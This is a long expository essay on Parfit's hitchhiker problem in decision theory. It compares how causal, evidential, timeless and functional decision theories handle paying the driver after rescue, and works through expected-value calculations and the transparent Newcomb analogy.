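# Parfit's hitchhiker after the rescue: what timeless, updateless and functional decision theory tell the agent to do

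## The hitchhiker's problem and the choice in the city

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between acts, given what she believes and wants. A traveller is dying in a desert. A passing driver can take her to the city, but he will do so only if he foresees that she will pay him after they arrive. By the time she has to pay, she has already been rescued. Should she pay?

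The two best-known theories of rational choice, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, recommend opposite actions in many problems that involve prediction. Here both recommend keeping the money, so a traveller who follows either theory will probably die in the desert. Dissatisfaction with results like this one led to three newer theories: timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky developed in 2009 and 2010; updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009; and functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2017.

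### From a stranded motorist to a dying hitchhiker

The problem is named after the British philosopher Derek Parfit, although his own story has no hitchhiker and nobody's life is at stake. His *Reasons and Persons* (1984) examines the Self-interest Theory, on which each person has one supremely rational aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him. To show how someone could do worse by never acting against his own interests, Parfit imagined his car breaking down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver around, a stranger, and promises a great reward for a lift home, but he can pay it only once they get there. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", Parfit's term for a person who never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows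 he would break the promise. The stranger can tell that he is lying and drives on without him.

In the first printing, the motorist then spends the night in the desert. Parfit reworded the scene for the corrected reprint of 1987, where the stranger leaves the motorist stranded for an unspecified time. Parfit was interested in the motorist's character. It would have been better for the motorist to be trustworthy, disposed to keep promises even when doing so would be worse for him, although paying would still be irrational according to the Self-interest Theory.

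In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky (2009) changed the problem so that the traveller is running out of water and will soon die. She and the driver are both perfectly selfish, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading fleeting facial expressions. He offers to take her to town if it is in his interest, and asks whether she will give him $100 from a cash machine when they get there. She says yes, he sees that she is lying, and he drives off. Yudkowsky replaced the transparency of Parfit's traveller with the driver's skill at reading people, which makes the driver a predictor of what she will do.

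Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put numbers on the case. The price of the ride is $1,000, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left to die costs the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. That gives three outcomes:

| What happens | Payoff to the hitchhiker |
|---|---|
| The driver leaves her in the desert | −1,000,000 |
| The driver takes her to the city and she pays | −1,000 |
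| The driver takes her to the city and she does not pay | 0 |

A free ride is the best outcome for her, but a driver this accurate will seldom give one.

The problem does not require a promise. Joe Carlsmith's version, in *Can you control the past?* (2021), has no conversation. The driver is an extremely accurate predictor who takes the traveller to the city if he predicts that she will withdraw ten thousand dollars and give it to him.

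The case is hard because nothing in the city rewards payment. The driver cannot enforce the deal, and the hitchhiker does not care about his welfare, will never meet him again, has no reputation to protect and will feel no guilt. The assumption about guilt is easy to forget, but it matters because Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to measure everything the agent cares about. If cheating her rescuer would trouble her as much as losing $5,000, keeping the money would be worth −$5,000 to her and paying −$1,000, so she should pay on any sensible theory. Carlsmith feels happy to pay, but he suspects that gratitude and promise-keeping are influencing his reaction. He suggests replacing the driver with a mean, non-conscious AI system that demands only that the hitchhiker burn the money in the street, and that destroys itself before she reaches the cash machine. Anyone who would still burn the money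 is responding to the structure of the problem rather than to gratitude.

### Updating, policies and two theories of choice

Updating means revising one's probabilities based on what one has observed. In the desert, the traveller might think she has a 50% chance of reaching the city. Once she is standing at the cash machine, that probability is 1, and the probability that the driver left her behind is 0.

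A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. Paying is an act, and "if in the city, pay" is a policy. The hitchhiker has only one observation to plan for, so she has just two policies to choose between, paying or refusing if she gets to the city. Whether she evaluates the policy or the act still matters, because she can evaluate a policy by the probabilities she held before the driver decided, when she might still die. If she updates first and then evaluates the act, she compares only cases in which she is already safe.

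Under both causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should evaluate her acts given everything she has observed so far. Under CDT, she should choose the act with the best effects. For each act, she holds fixed whatever it cannot influence and works out what would follow. Under EDT, she should choose the act that would be the best news. For each act, she supposes she has learned that she will perform it and considers how good the world then looks.

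The two usually coincide, since most acts are good news because of their good effects. They differ in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A containing $1,000 and an opaque box B. She may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice, putting $1,000,000 in B if the prediction was that she would take only B and leaving B empty otherwise.

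A follower of CDT reasons that she cannot influence what is in B. Let *p* be her probability that B is full. Taking only B is worth *p* × 1,000,000 to her, and taking both is worth 1,000 more, so she takes both whatever *p* is. A follower of EDT instead uses the probability that B is full given each act. Given that she takes only B, that probability is 99%, so she values the act at 990,000. Given that she takes both, it is 1%, so she values the act at 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. She therefore takes only B. To a causal theorist, her choice is "auspicious but not efficacious", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* applies to a similar case.

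Yudkowsky and Soares write the two rules in a common notation. *V* is the value of the outcome, OBS is what the agent has observed, and E stands for the expected, or probability-weighted average, value:

- EDT: choose the act *a* that maximises E(*V* | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*)
- CDT: choose the act *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

The "do" marks an intervention, in which the agent sets the act directly in her model of the world and recomputes only what the act causes. This is the only difference between the rules. Both include OBS = *x*, so both theories are updateful, meaning that they evaluate options using probabilities the agent has already revised on what she sees. This makes no difference in the original Newcomb problem, because she sees no evidence about the prediction.

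### Why both theories advise refusal

A follower of CDT in the city has observed that she is there, so she no longer considers the possibility of being left in the desert. The driver made his prediction hours ago, and nothing she does at the cash machine can change it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the same account, in which the agent keeps the driver's prediction fixed, so paying loses her $1,000 and changes nothing else. She compares −1,000 with 0 and refuses to pay.

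One might expect EDT to do better. It recommends leaving the thousand in Newcomb's problem, and refusing to pay is ordinarily terrible news, since the driver leaves nearly all refusers to die. But refusal is bad news only to someone who does not yet know whether the driver took her. The hitchhiker knows. If she now supposes that she refuses, she does not conclude that she is dying in the desert, because she can see that she isn't. She concludes that the driver has made one of his rare mistakes. With the observation in place, the expected value is −1,000 if she pays and 0 if she does not, exactly as for CDT. (The comparison requires that she give each act some probability above zero, since nobody can condition on what she is certain will not happen.)

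This reasoning would not hurt her if she could hide it from the driver. But in the desert she can already work out that, by following her theory, she will not pay when she reaches the cash machine. If she says that she will pay, she is lying, and the driver catches 99 lies in 100. He leaves her, and she ends up with −1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares draw this conclusion for followers of both CDT and EDT.

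Parfit raised and rejected the objection that the hitchhiker could save her life by simply deciding, in the desert, to keep her word. A person who knows that he never does what will be worse for him knows that he will not pay, and he cannot decide to do something that he knows he will not do. If he can decide to pay, he must believe that he is not that sort of person. The same holds for a committed follower of CDT or EDT. She can tell herself that she will pay, but she can also see that she will have no reason to do so later.

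A device that changed the payoffs would get the traveller rescued. Carlsmith imagines strapping on a bomb that will blow off his arm in the city unless he pays. Paying is then the better act, and the driver can see this, so the traveller lives. Followers of both theories would accept such a device in the desert. So before the ride, each theory favours an arrangement that forces the traveller to pay, although after the ride it advises against paying if there is no such device. Her values have not changed in between, and she has learned only that the driver took her.

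### The same choice with two boxes

A variant of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares credit it to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) and call it the transparent Newcomb problem. Both boxes are now see-through, so the agent knows what the predictor did before she chooses. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 in box A behind upon seeing both boxes full. The agent looks, and both are full. The parts correspond to the hitchhiker's situation as follows:

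| Transparent Newcomb problem | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|
| The predictor | The driver |
| Predicts whether the agent will leave $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes | Predicts whether the agent will pay $1,000 on finding herself in the city |
| Puts $1,000,000 in box B | Gives the ride, which averts a loss of $1,000,000 |
| The agent sees that B is full | The agent sees that she is in the city |
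| She takes only B | She pays |
| She takes both boxes | She keeps the money |
| The predictor leaves B empty | The driver leaves her in the desert |

The payoffs also match. An agent who takes two full boxes gets 1,001,000, one who takes only a full B gets 1,000,000, and one who finds B empty and takes the thousand gets 1,000. Subtracting 1,001,000 from each figure gives 0, −1,000 and −1,000,000, which are the hitchhiker's three payoffs. Subtracting the same amount from every outcome doesn't change how the options compare.

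The two problems differ slightly, because an agent who sees an empty box B can still choose between taking the thousand from box A and leaving with nothing, while a hitchhiker left in the desert has no further choice to make. The difference would be larger in Drescher's own version, at least as Yudkowsky described it in 2009. In that version, the predictor fills B only if she predicts that the agent will take B alone whether it looks full or empty, and the hitchhiker's problem has no counterpart to the requirement about an empty box.

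When box B is transparent, EDT reverses its advice and recommends taking both boxes. The agent can see the million, so taking both boxes is no longer evidence that it is missing. She values taking both at 1,001,000 and taking only box B at 1,000,000, and CDT gives the same figures. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends CDT, calls taking both boxes the rational choice because it guarantees the agent $1,000 more. He grants that most people who take both go home with $1,000, while almost all of those who take one box go home with a million.

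Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of how the two cases are described. One emphasizes cash in plain view, while the other emphasizes death in the desert and makes refusing to pay a betrayal of someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That seems right, but it applies as much to the intuition that one obviously ought to pay the driver as to the intuition that one obviously ought to take the extra thousand. The equivalence of the two cases shows that they need the same answer, but not which answer is correct.

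In both cases the agent can see that she already has what she most wanted. Under CDT and EDT, she treats this as settled before comparing her options, so only the $1,000 affects her choice. But an agent who reasons this way will rarely see the city or the full box, because the driver and the predictor can anticipate her reasoning. This raises the question of how an agent should use the knowledge that she is already safe.

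## How the driver's prediction depends on what the hitchhiker will do

The hitchhiker reached the city because the driver had judged, hours earlier, that she would pay when she got there. He could judge this reliably only if something in the desert already reflected what she would do at the cash machine, as her face does in Yudkowsky's 2009 version.

### From her decision to the ride

A decision function is the abstract procedure that takes an agent's beliefs and observations and returns an act. The hitchhiker's decision function is whatever way of reasoning she will in fact use at the cash machine. It is connected to the ride as follows:

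1. For the observation "I am in the city", her decision function returns either "pay" or "refuse".
2. In the desert, she thinks ahead to the cash machine and forecasts which of the two it will be.
3. The driver asks whether she will pay, and she says yes, because he would drive off if she said no. If she expects to pay, her answer is sincere. If she expects to refuse, it is a lie.
4. Her face shows whether she is lying, and she cannot prevent this.
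5. The driver reads her face and concludes that she will pay or that she won't.
6. He takes her to the city or leaves her in the desert.

The hitchhiker's forecast of her own behavior affects her face, her face affects the driver's opinion, and his opinion determines whether she gets a ride. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) represents an agent's decision theory in a causal model as a variable separate from her act. In such a model, one could draw arrows from the hitchhiker's theory to her forecast, her face and the ride, and another from her theory to what she does at the cash machine. No arrow would run from what she does there back to the events in the desert.

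The hitchhiker's forecast of her own decision is harder to explain. She makes it hours before she decides in the city, so the decision cannot cause it. But if she is good at forecasting herself, it isn't a lucky guess either. She supposes that she is in the city and reasons as she would there. As *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* points out, a well-specified decision procedure returns the same result whenever and wherever someone gives it the same problem. (This holds even for an agent who settles some matters by tossing a coin, since she uses the same reasoning each time to decide to toss it.) So if she reasons correctly in the desert, she gets the answer she will get in the city.

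### Two calculators and a scribe

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this relation with an example from arithmetic. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one of them can be fairly sure that the other also shows 7336, although neither affects the other. A cosmic ray might have disturbed one of the circuits, but this small chance of error only weakens the connection. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function, meaning that both systems would behave differently if the function had a different output.

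Functional decision theory treats causation as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays. If it had displayed another number, she would have written that number instead, so her note depends on the calculator's output both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone does not create subjunctive dependence. If the scribe's calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

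The hitchhiker's reasoning in the desert and her reasoning in the city are like the two calculators. The driver, who reads the result off her face, is like the scribe. In Carlsmith's version, the driver and the hitchhiker don't talk, so the driver has to work out for himself what she will do, and he takes the place of one of the calculators.

This dependence doesn't require information to travel backwards in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that an agent who follows their theory knows it can't. But she thinks it makes no sense to imagine her decision function returning "refuse" in the city while an accurate forecast of the same function, made in the desert, is still "pay".

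The connection might simply be a common cause, since any two calculators on Earth share some causal history. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that calculators built by humans and by aliens on different sides of the universe would also agree about sums, without any shared history. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* describes the output of the agent's algorithm as in effect a "common cause" of her act and the prediction, but allows that "explanatory" may be a better word than "causal". The hitchhiker's case doesn't depend on the alien example, because her habits of thought are an ordinary common cause of her forecast in the desert and her act in the city. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept the full explanation of why the driver is right. The disagreement is about whether that explanation should matter to her at the cash machine, when she can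 no longer change the habits of thought she had in the desert.

The definition of subjunctive dependence also raises a logical difficulty. It refers to what would happen if a function had a different output, but a function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the hitchhiker's function returns "pay" for "I am in the city", it could no more have returned "refuse" than 6288 + 1048 could have been 3159. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of reasoning with counterpossibles, and they regard this as the main drawback of their theory compared with CDT.

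Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks that the difficulty rarely arises for human beings, because most people do not know exactly which function they are running. If "her decision function" means whichever function she turns out to use, it could return "refuse", since she might have been someone who reasons differently. The difficulty does arise for agents who are certain which function they use, such as a computer program that can read its own source code, or possibly a decision theorist with no doubts about her theory.

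### What each policy is worth in the desert

Before the driver has made up his mind, the traveller can work out what each policy is worth to her. Let *p* be the probability that he predicts her correctly, whichever policy she has. If she is a payer, he takes her with probability *p* and wrongly leaves her behind with probability 1 − *p*. If she is a refuser, he leaves her with probability *p* and wrongly gives her a free ride with probability 1 − *p*. With the payoffs from before and *p* = 0.99:

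- Paying: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- Refusing: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

Paying is better by 979,010. A payer's expected loss is 10,990, of which 10,000 comes from the 1% chance that the driver takes her for a liar.

More generally, let *L* be the value of her life and *c* the price of the ride. Paying is worth −*pc* − (1 − *p*)*L* and refusing is worth −*pL*, so paying is better when

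(2*p* − 1)*L* > *pc*.

With *L* = 1,000,000 and *c* = 1,000, this holds when *p* exceeds 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 0.50025, so the driver only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes the belief that problems of this kind need a perfect predictor as a common misconception. By the same inequality, being a payer is worth it up to a price of about $990,000 if the driver is right 99% of the time, and about $333,000 if he is right 60% of the time.

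These figures assume that the driver is equally good at recognising payers and refusers. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states the same assumption for Newcomb's problem and notes that a predictor's overall success rate cannot replace it. If 99 travellers in 100 would pay, a driver who predicts that everyone will pay, and so takes everyone, is right 99% of the time but fails to recognise any refuser. To allow for such drivers, let *a* be the probability that the driver takes a payer and *b* the probability that he takes a refuser. Paying is then better when (*a* − *b*)*L* > *ac*. For the driver who takes everyone, *a* and *b* are both 1, so being a payer does not improve a traveller's chance of rescue and leaves him worse off by *c*.

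The difference between *a* and *b* must also come from the traveller's own decision function. A driver who has noticed that people in sturdy boots usually pay and people in sandals usually don't might be right seven times in ten, far above the threshold of 0.50025. But if a traveller in sandals becomes a payer, he will still leave her behind, because he is judging by her footwear. His predictions correlate with what travellers do, as the colours of the pink calculators match, but they do not depend on what this traveller would do, so *a* and *b* are equal for her.

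Neal takes a similar view of every predictor who relies on statistical patterns in information such as people's ages, school grades or places of birth. Such a predictor could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but Neal argues that taking both is the rational choice. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts. The agent could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation, so even CDT would recommend taking one box, because her choice might cause the predictor to fill the opaque box.

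Parfit's driver observes the result of the hitchhiker's own thinking. He doesn't go by her age or her shoes, and he doesn't simulate her, so neither description fits him well. Neal also insists that the agent in Newcomb's problem must have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because anything she thought beforehand might causally influence the prediction. The hitchhiker does much of her thinking before the driver makes his prediction, and it influences him because what she concludes in the desert shows on her face. He can therefore be very accurate without exotic technology, provided she later does what she concluded she would do.

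### Detecting lies and predicting acts

That proviso matters because a lie detector can only reveal whether the traveller believes what she is saying. The driver wants to know whether she will pay, and she may be wrong about that. She might sincerely say yes and then decide in the city that she would rather keep the thousand dollars. She would not have lied, and the driver would have read her face correctly, but he still would not be paid. People do change their minds, and Neal objects to accounts of Newcomb's problem on which an agent has in effect made her decision before she has considered the question.

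Yudkowsky and Soares set this complication aside by assuming that their agents are smart enough to know what they would do in the city. On that assumption, a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy also predicts payment with 99% accuracy. It is easy to work out what happens without it. Let *s* be the probability that the traveller forecasts her own act correctly, and *d* the probability that the driver correctly reads whether she is sincere. Suppose that their errors are independent and that she says yes in any case. The driver predicts her act correctly if both of them are right, or if both are wrong and the two mistakes cancel out. His effective accuracy is therefore

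*p* = *sd* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*).

If *s* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.99, this is 0.9405 + 0.0005 = 0.941. Paying is then worth −59,941 and refusing −941,000, so paying is still much better. But a payer's risk of being left behind has risen from 1% to 5.9%, almost entirely because of her own errors as a forecaster.

The formula can also be written as 2*p* − 1 = (2*s* − 1)(2*d* − 1), so her self-knowledge and his skill matter equally. If her sincere beliefs about what she will do are no better than guesses (*s* = 0.5), then *p* is 0.5 even if he detects lies perfectly, and it is no longer worth being a payer.

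A refuser does best if she sincerely but mistakenly believes that she will pay, because a driver with *d* = 0.99 will then give her a free ride 99 times in 100. A committed follower of CDT or EDT can foresee her own refusal, so she can't hold this belief, but a more confused follower of either theory might hold it and survive.

### A driver who is never wrong

Now suppose that the driver's predictions are always correct. Every payer loses 1,000 and every refuser loses 1,000,000, so the comparison is simpler than before. But it is harder to say what the driver is predicting. He never takes a refuser to the city, so it is unclear what it means to say what a refuser would do there.

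*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a LessWrong post by Chris Leong (2018), argues that the usual way of posing the question leads to a contradiction. If the driver is infallible, supposing that he has brought a hitchhiker who won't pay to the city contradicts the problem's description. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one could prove both that she pays and that she doesn't.

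One way to let a refuser reach the city is to give the driver a tiny error rate. In Leong's example, someone draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. If it is 1, the driver takes the traveller whether or not she would pay. Otherwise he judges her perfectly. Even if the number is 120, we can easily imagine that it had been 1. But this changes the problem, and an agent might reasonably treat a perfect driver differently from a nearly perfect one.

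Leong preferred to distinguish a situation from the input that represents it to the agent. If the driver is infallible, a refuser cannot be in the city, but her decision function still returns something for the input "I am in the city", just as a computer program does something with any input, even if it only crashes. A driver who could read the program could feed it that input in the desert and observe the output. On this proposal, we can meaningfully ask how someone would respond to an input representing an impossible situation, even though it is meaningless to ask what she would do in the situation itself. Leong then realised that updateless decision theory already worked in much the same way, and wrote a second post, *A Short Note on UDT*, to point this out.

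Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum, objected to the word "meaningless". He argued that one can reason about an impossible situation with an agent in it and work out how that agent would think. If she can't tell from what she observes whether her situation is possible, she should not conclude that it is just because she seems to be in it. Her reasoning there can still matter, because a predictor in a possible situation may be asking what she would do in an impossible one. Her decision may even determine whether her situation is possible, as the hitchhiker's does.

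In the discussion below *A Short Note on UDT*, Nesov suggested that people usually treat the desert and the city as separate scenes. They can then imagine an agent in the city who remembers that the driver expected her to refuse to pay, and let her decide what to do. He thought that replacing situations with observations made the problem easier to describe but would make unfamiliar cases harder to reason about. Leong replied that the agent could work out that this scene was impossible. He said she would then need a logic that tolerates contradictions, and it was unclear how to justify choosing one such logic over another.

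For Parfit's hitchhiker, it makes little difference who was right, because on either view there is a definite answer to how a refuser would respond to finding herself in the city, and the driver can predict that response. Leong's formulation seems safer because it requires no special logic.

The same idea resolves a problem with careless descriptions of the transparent Newcomb problem, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) discusses. Suppose the predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only that box, and the agent follows the rule "take only box B if and only if the million is absent". If she fills the box, the agent sees the million and takes both boxes. If she leaves it empty, the agent takes only box B. Her prediction is wrong in both cases, so no predictor could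 be accurate about this agent, even though the problem describes a highly accurate one.

The contradiction does not depend on backward causation. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it remains if one claims only a statistical pattern, with the box full in 99% of the cases where the agent takes one box and empty in 99% of the cases where she takes both. This agent's rule makes that claim false. Their graph of the careless version contains a loop, because the act depends on what the agent sees, what she sees depends on the prediction, and the prediction depends on the act.

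MacDermott and colleagues cite a philosopher who forbids agents to follow such rules, but they prefer to change what the predictor predicts. In their version, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's, the predictor predicts only what the agent would do *if she saw that box B was full*. The contrary agent would take both boxes if she saw the million, so the predictor leaves box B empty. The agent then follows her rule, takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The prediction was correct, because it was about what she would have done if the box had been full. The change also removes the loop, because the prediction now depends on the agent's rule for responding to what she sees, and she has that rule before she sees anything.

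Suppose that the driver takes the hitchhiker if and only if he predicts that she will pay, and that his predictions are always true. He could still leave every honest traveller to die, where an honest traveller is one who would certainly pay if she reached the city. If he predicts that she will pay, he takes her and she pays. But if he predicts that she won't pay, he leaves her in the desert, where she dies without paying anyone, so that prediction is true as well. To rule this out, he must correctly predict whether she will pay *if she finds herself in the city*, and for an honest traveller the only correct answer is yes.

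## What timeless decision theory does with the fact of rescue

The driver predicts how the hitchhiker will respond to finding herself in the city. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), she still takes this prediction into account at the cash machine. But TDT also lets her use what she has observed, and she can see that the driver has already brought her to the city. Yudkowsky holds that a follower of TDT pays. There is also a simple argument that she refuses, and the published statements of the theory are not detailed enough to rule it out.

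### A variable for the decision

In August 2009, Wei Dai asked Yudkowsky why he had not said earlier that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Someone may know exactly how a calculator works and still not know what it will display, because she hasn't done the sum. Yudkowsky replied with a summary of the theory, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). In short, an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she is carrying out, everywhere that computation is run or simulated.

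The theory uses causal graphs, diagrams with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. An ordinary causal graph can give the wrong probabilities when two machines do the same calculation. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper *Timeless Decision Theory* gives the example of two calculators about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer knows everything about the state of both machines. She also knows that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and gives each a 50% chance. Because she knows the machines' state, an ordinary graph treats their displays as independent, which implies a 25% chance that both will show 669,186, when the chance should be 50%.

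Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a node for the product itself, with arrows to both displays. The node represents the observer's uncertainty about the answer, which she treats as she would uncertainty about a common cause. He does not claim that the product exists somewhere and acts on the calculators.

He gives an agent's decision a node of the same kind. The paper distinguishes an algorithm, such as "multiply by three", whose output varies with its input, from a computation, which has all its inputs filled in and so has one fixed output. In these terms, the hitchhiker's decision function is an algorithm, and "what to do, given that I am in the city" is a computation. In a graph of her problem, one arrow goes from the node for this computation to what she does at the cash machine. Another goes to the driver's forecast in the desert, which determines whether she gets the ride.

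The driver sometimes misreads faces, so his prediction does not always match the output of the agent's computation. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky handles imperfect predictors by drawing an arrow from that computation to the prediction and adding a source of error. He calls this solution somewhat ad hoc, but he points the arrow that way because changing how the agent decides would change the prediction, while changing the prediction would not change her decision.

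In her causal model, a follower of CDT intervenes on her act, which does not affect the ride, whereas a follower of TDT intervenes on the output of her computation, and both the act and the ride depend on that output.

### The formula

With its notation tidied a little, the rule in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* is to choose the act *A* that maximises

Σ Utility(*O*) × P(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe),

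where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *O*. The symbols have the following meanings:

- *A* is an act the agent could choose, here paying or refusing.
- *O* is an outcome, and Utility(*O*) is its value to her.
- P is a probability that she works out from her causal graph, including the nodes for computations.
- "This computation" is the one she is using to evaluate the formula. The formula therefore refers to itself, which Yudkowsky arranges with a device borrowed from Gödel's work in logic.
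- The arrow □→ stands for "if this were so, that would follow". To evaluate it, she intervenes on the node for her output, setting it to *A*.
- The upright bar means "given", and "rest of universe" is what she takes as given.

Yudkowsky's main example in 2010 is Newcomb's problem with an agent called Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. At seven in the morning the predictor copies Andy, lets the copy choose and fills box B if the copy takes only that box. Andy chooses at eight. In the causal graph, one node represents the output of Andy's computation and has arrows to both his choice and the copy's. The copy therefore chooses as Andy does, and box B is full if he sets the node to "only B" and empty if he sets it to "both", so he takes only B and gets the million.

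Suppose Andy had expected, with 60% confidence, to take only B, and so had also given a 60% chance to box B being full. The 60% would not affect his decision, because he evaluates each act as if he were certain that his computation returns it. He has also seen nothing that depends on his output, since box B is opaque. But the hitchhiker has seen that she is in the city, which does depend on her output and corresponds to Andy seeing inside the box.

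The formula does not specify how she should use that observation. "Rest of universe" might cover everything she knows apart from her decision, which would include the ride. Under a longer version of the rule in the same post, the agent conditions on the "known initial conditions of your decision computation", meaning that she revises her probabilities given the state from which her deliberation starts. At the cash machine, that state includes her memory of the ride. On either wording she takes the rescue as given, but her output also affects it.

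### Arguments for paying and for refusing

Yudkowsky's post lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that both CDT and EDT lose and that TDT solves if one sets up the causal graph correctly. The post omits the worked examples, but judging from the graph, the hitchhiker, safe in the city, would probably imagine her computation returning "refuse" and infer that the driver would then almost certainly have foreseen this and left her. Refusing therefore looks disastrous to her even though she knows she is safe, because she is imagining a traveller who had reasoned differently all along and would hardly ever have reached the city.

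The argument for refusal begins with the fact that TDT is updateful, meaning that the agent conditions on what she has observed. If the hitchhiker gives no weight to cases in which the driver left her, she makes the same comparison as CDT and EDT, in which paying only costs her $1,000. An infallible driver would never have brought a refuser to the city, but a driver with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ could have. That rate is far too small to matter to anyone in the desert, but once an agent has updated on being in the city, it makes no difference to her how improbable it was that a refuser would get there.

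On LessWrong, riceissa (2019), in *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, classified TDT as updateful and gave its formula in two notations. In the first, which follows an earlier paper by Hintze, the probability of an outcome *O* is

P(TDT(*s*) := *a* □→ *O* | *s*).

Here *s* is what the agent observes and *a* is an act. The second uses the notation in which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote CDT and EDT:

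P(OUTCOME = *O* | OBS = *s*, true(TDT(*s*) = *a*)).

riceissa presents the second as a rewriting of the first, and for many problems it is. For the hitchhiker, the two can give opposite advice. In the second formula, the observation and the imagined output stand side by side, so she considers only cases in which she has that output *and* is in the city. In the first, the observation can serve as evidence about what actually happened, while the statement to the left of the bar describes what would have happened instead. What would have happened may include being left in the desert.

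### Updating after the intervention

The two formulas differ in the order of two steps, updating on the observation and intervening on the output. The order usually doesn't matter. Someone who sees rain and is deciding whether to take an umbrella can update on the rain and then imagine each choice, or imagine each choice in every kind of weather and then discard the dry days. Both orders give the same comparison because her choice doesn't affect the weather. But in TDT's graph, the hitchhiker's choice does affect what she sees, so the order matters.

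Suppose she intervenes first and updates afterwards. She imagines 10,000 cases in which her computation returns "pay", and a driver with 99% accuracy takes her to the city in 9,900 of them. She imagines another 10,000 in which it returns "refuse", and he takes her in 100. Then she updates on being in the city by discarding the cases in which he left her. In the remaining cases, her payoff is −1,000 if she pays and 0 if she refuses, so she refuses.

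An agent who holds the rescue fixed compares only the cases in which she got the ride. The driver's accuracy affects only how many cases she discards, and a more accurate driver would leave fewer agents who refuse to pay in the comparison. She accepts that her output influences whether she gets the ride, but she discards every case in which that influence would have hurt her.

### Updating before the intervention

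In the other order, the hitchhiker first learns from the rescue and then stops treating it as fixed. She uses the ride to infer what she can about this driver and how he reads her. Keeping that information, she imagines each possible output in turn and works out whether a driver like this would have rescued her.

The calculation below is not Yudkowsky's. It applies his formula, read in this way, to the payoffs from before. Assume that the driver judges the hitchhiker correctly with probability 0.99, whichever output she has, and that otherwise he gets her exactly wrong. Let *q* be the probability she gave to paying before she took account of the ride. There are two ways in which she could have reached the city. Either she is a payer and he judged her correctly, which has probability 0.99*q*, or she is a refuser and he made a mistake, which has probability 0.01(1 − *q*). Given that he took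 her, the probability that he judged correctly is therefore

*a* = 0.99*q* / (0.99*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*)).

Now she intervenes. If her output is "pay", a driver who judges correctly takes her and she loses 1,000, while one who judges wrongly leaves her to die. If it is "refuse", the driver who judges correctly leaves her and the mistaken one gives her a free ride. The values are

- Paying: −1,000*a* − 1,000,000(1 − *a*)
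- Refusing: −1,000,000*a*

For several values of *q*, this gives:

| Prior probability of paying (*q*) | Probability that the driver judged correctly (*a*) | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | −1,102 | −999,898 | Pay |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | −10,990 | −990,000 | Pay |
| 0.1 | 0.917 | −84,250 | −916,667 | Pay |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | −500,500 | −500,000 | Refuse |
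| 0.001 | 0.090 | −909,926 | −90,164 | Refuse |
| 0 | 0 | −1,000,000 | 0 | Refuse |

At *q* = 0.5, the figures match those she would have calculated in the desert, because someone who thinks she is equally likely to pay or refuse learns nothing from her rescue about whether the driver judged her correctly. She pays, as she would at any *q* above about 0.01001.

Below that, the rescue leads her to favor refusing. If she was almost sure that she would refuse, the most likely explanation of the ride is that the driver mispredicted her. A driver who was going to mispredict her would have left her behind if she had been a payer. She therefore concludes that being a refuser saved her life, so refusing looks better than paying by far more than the $1,000 at stake.

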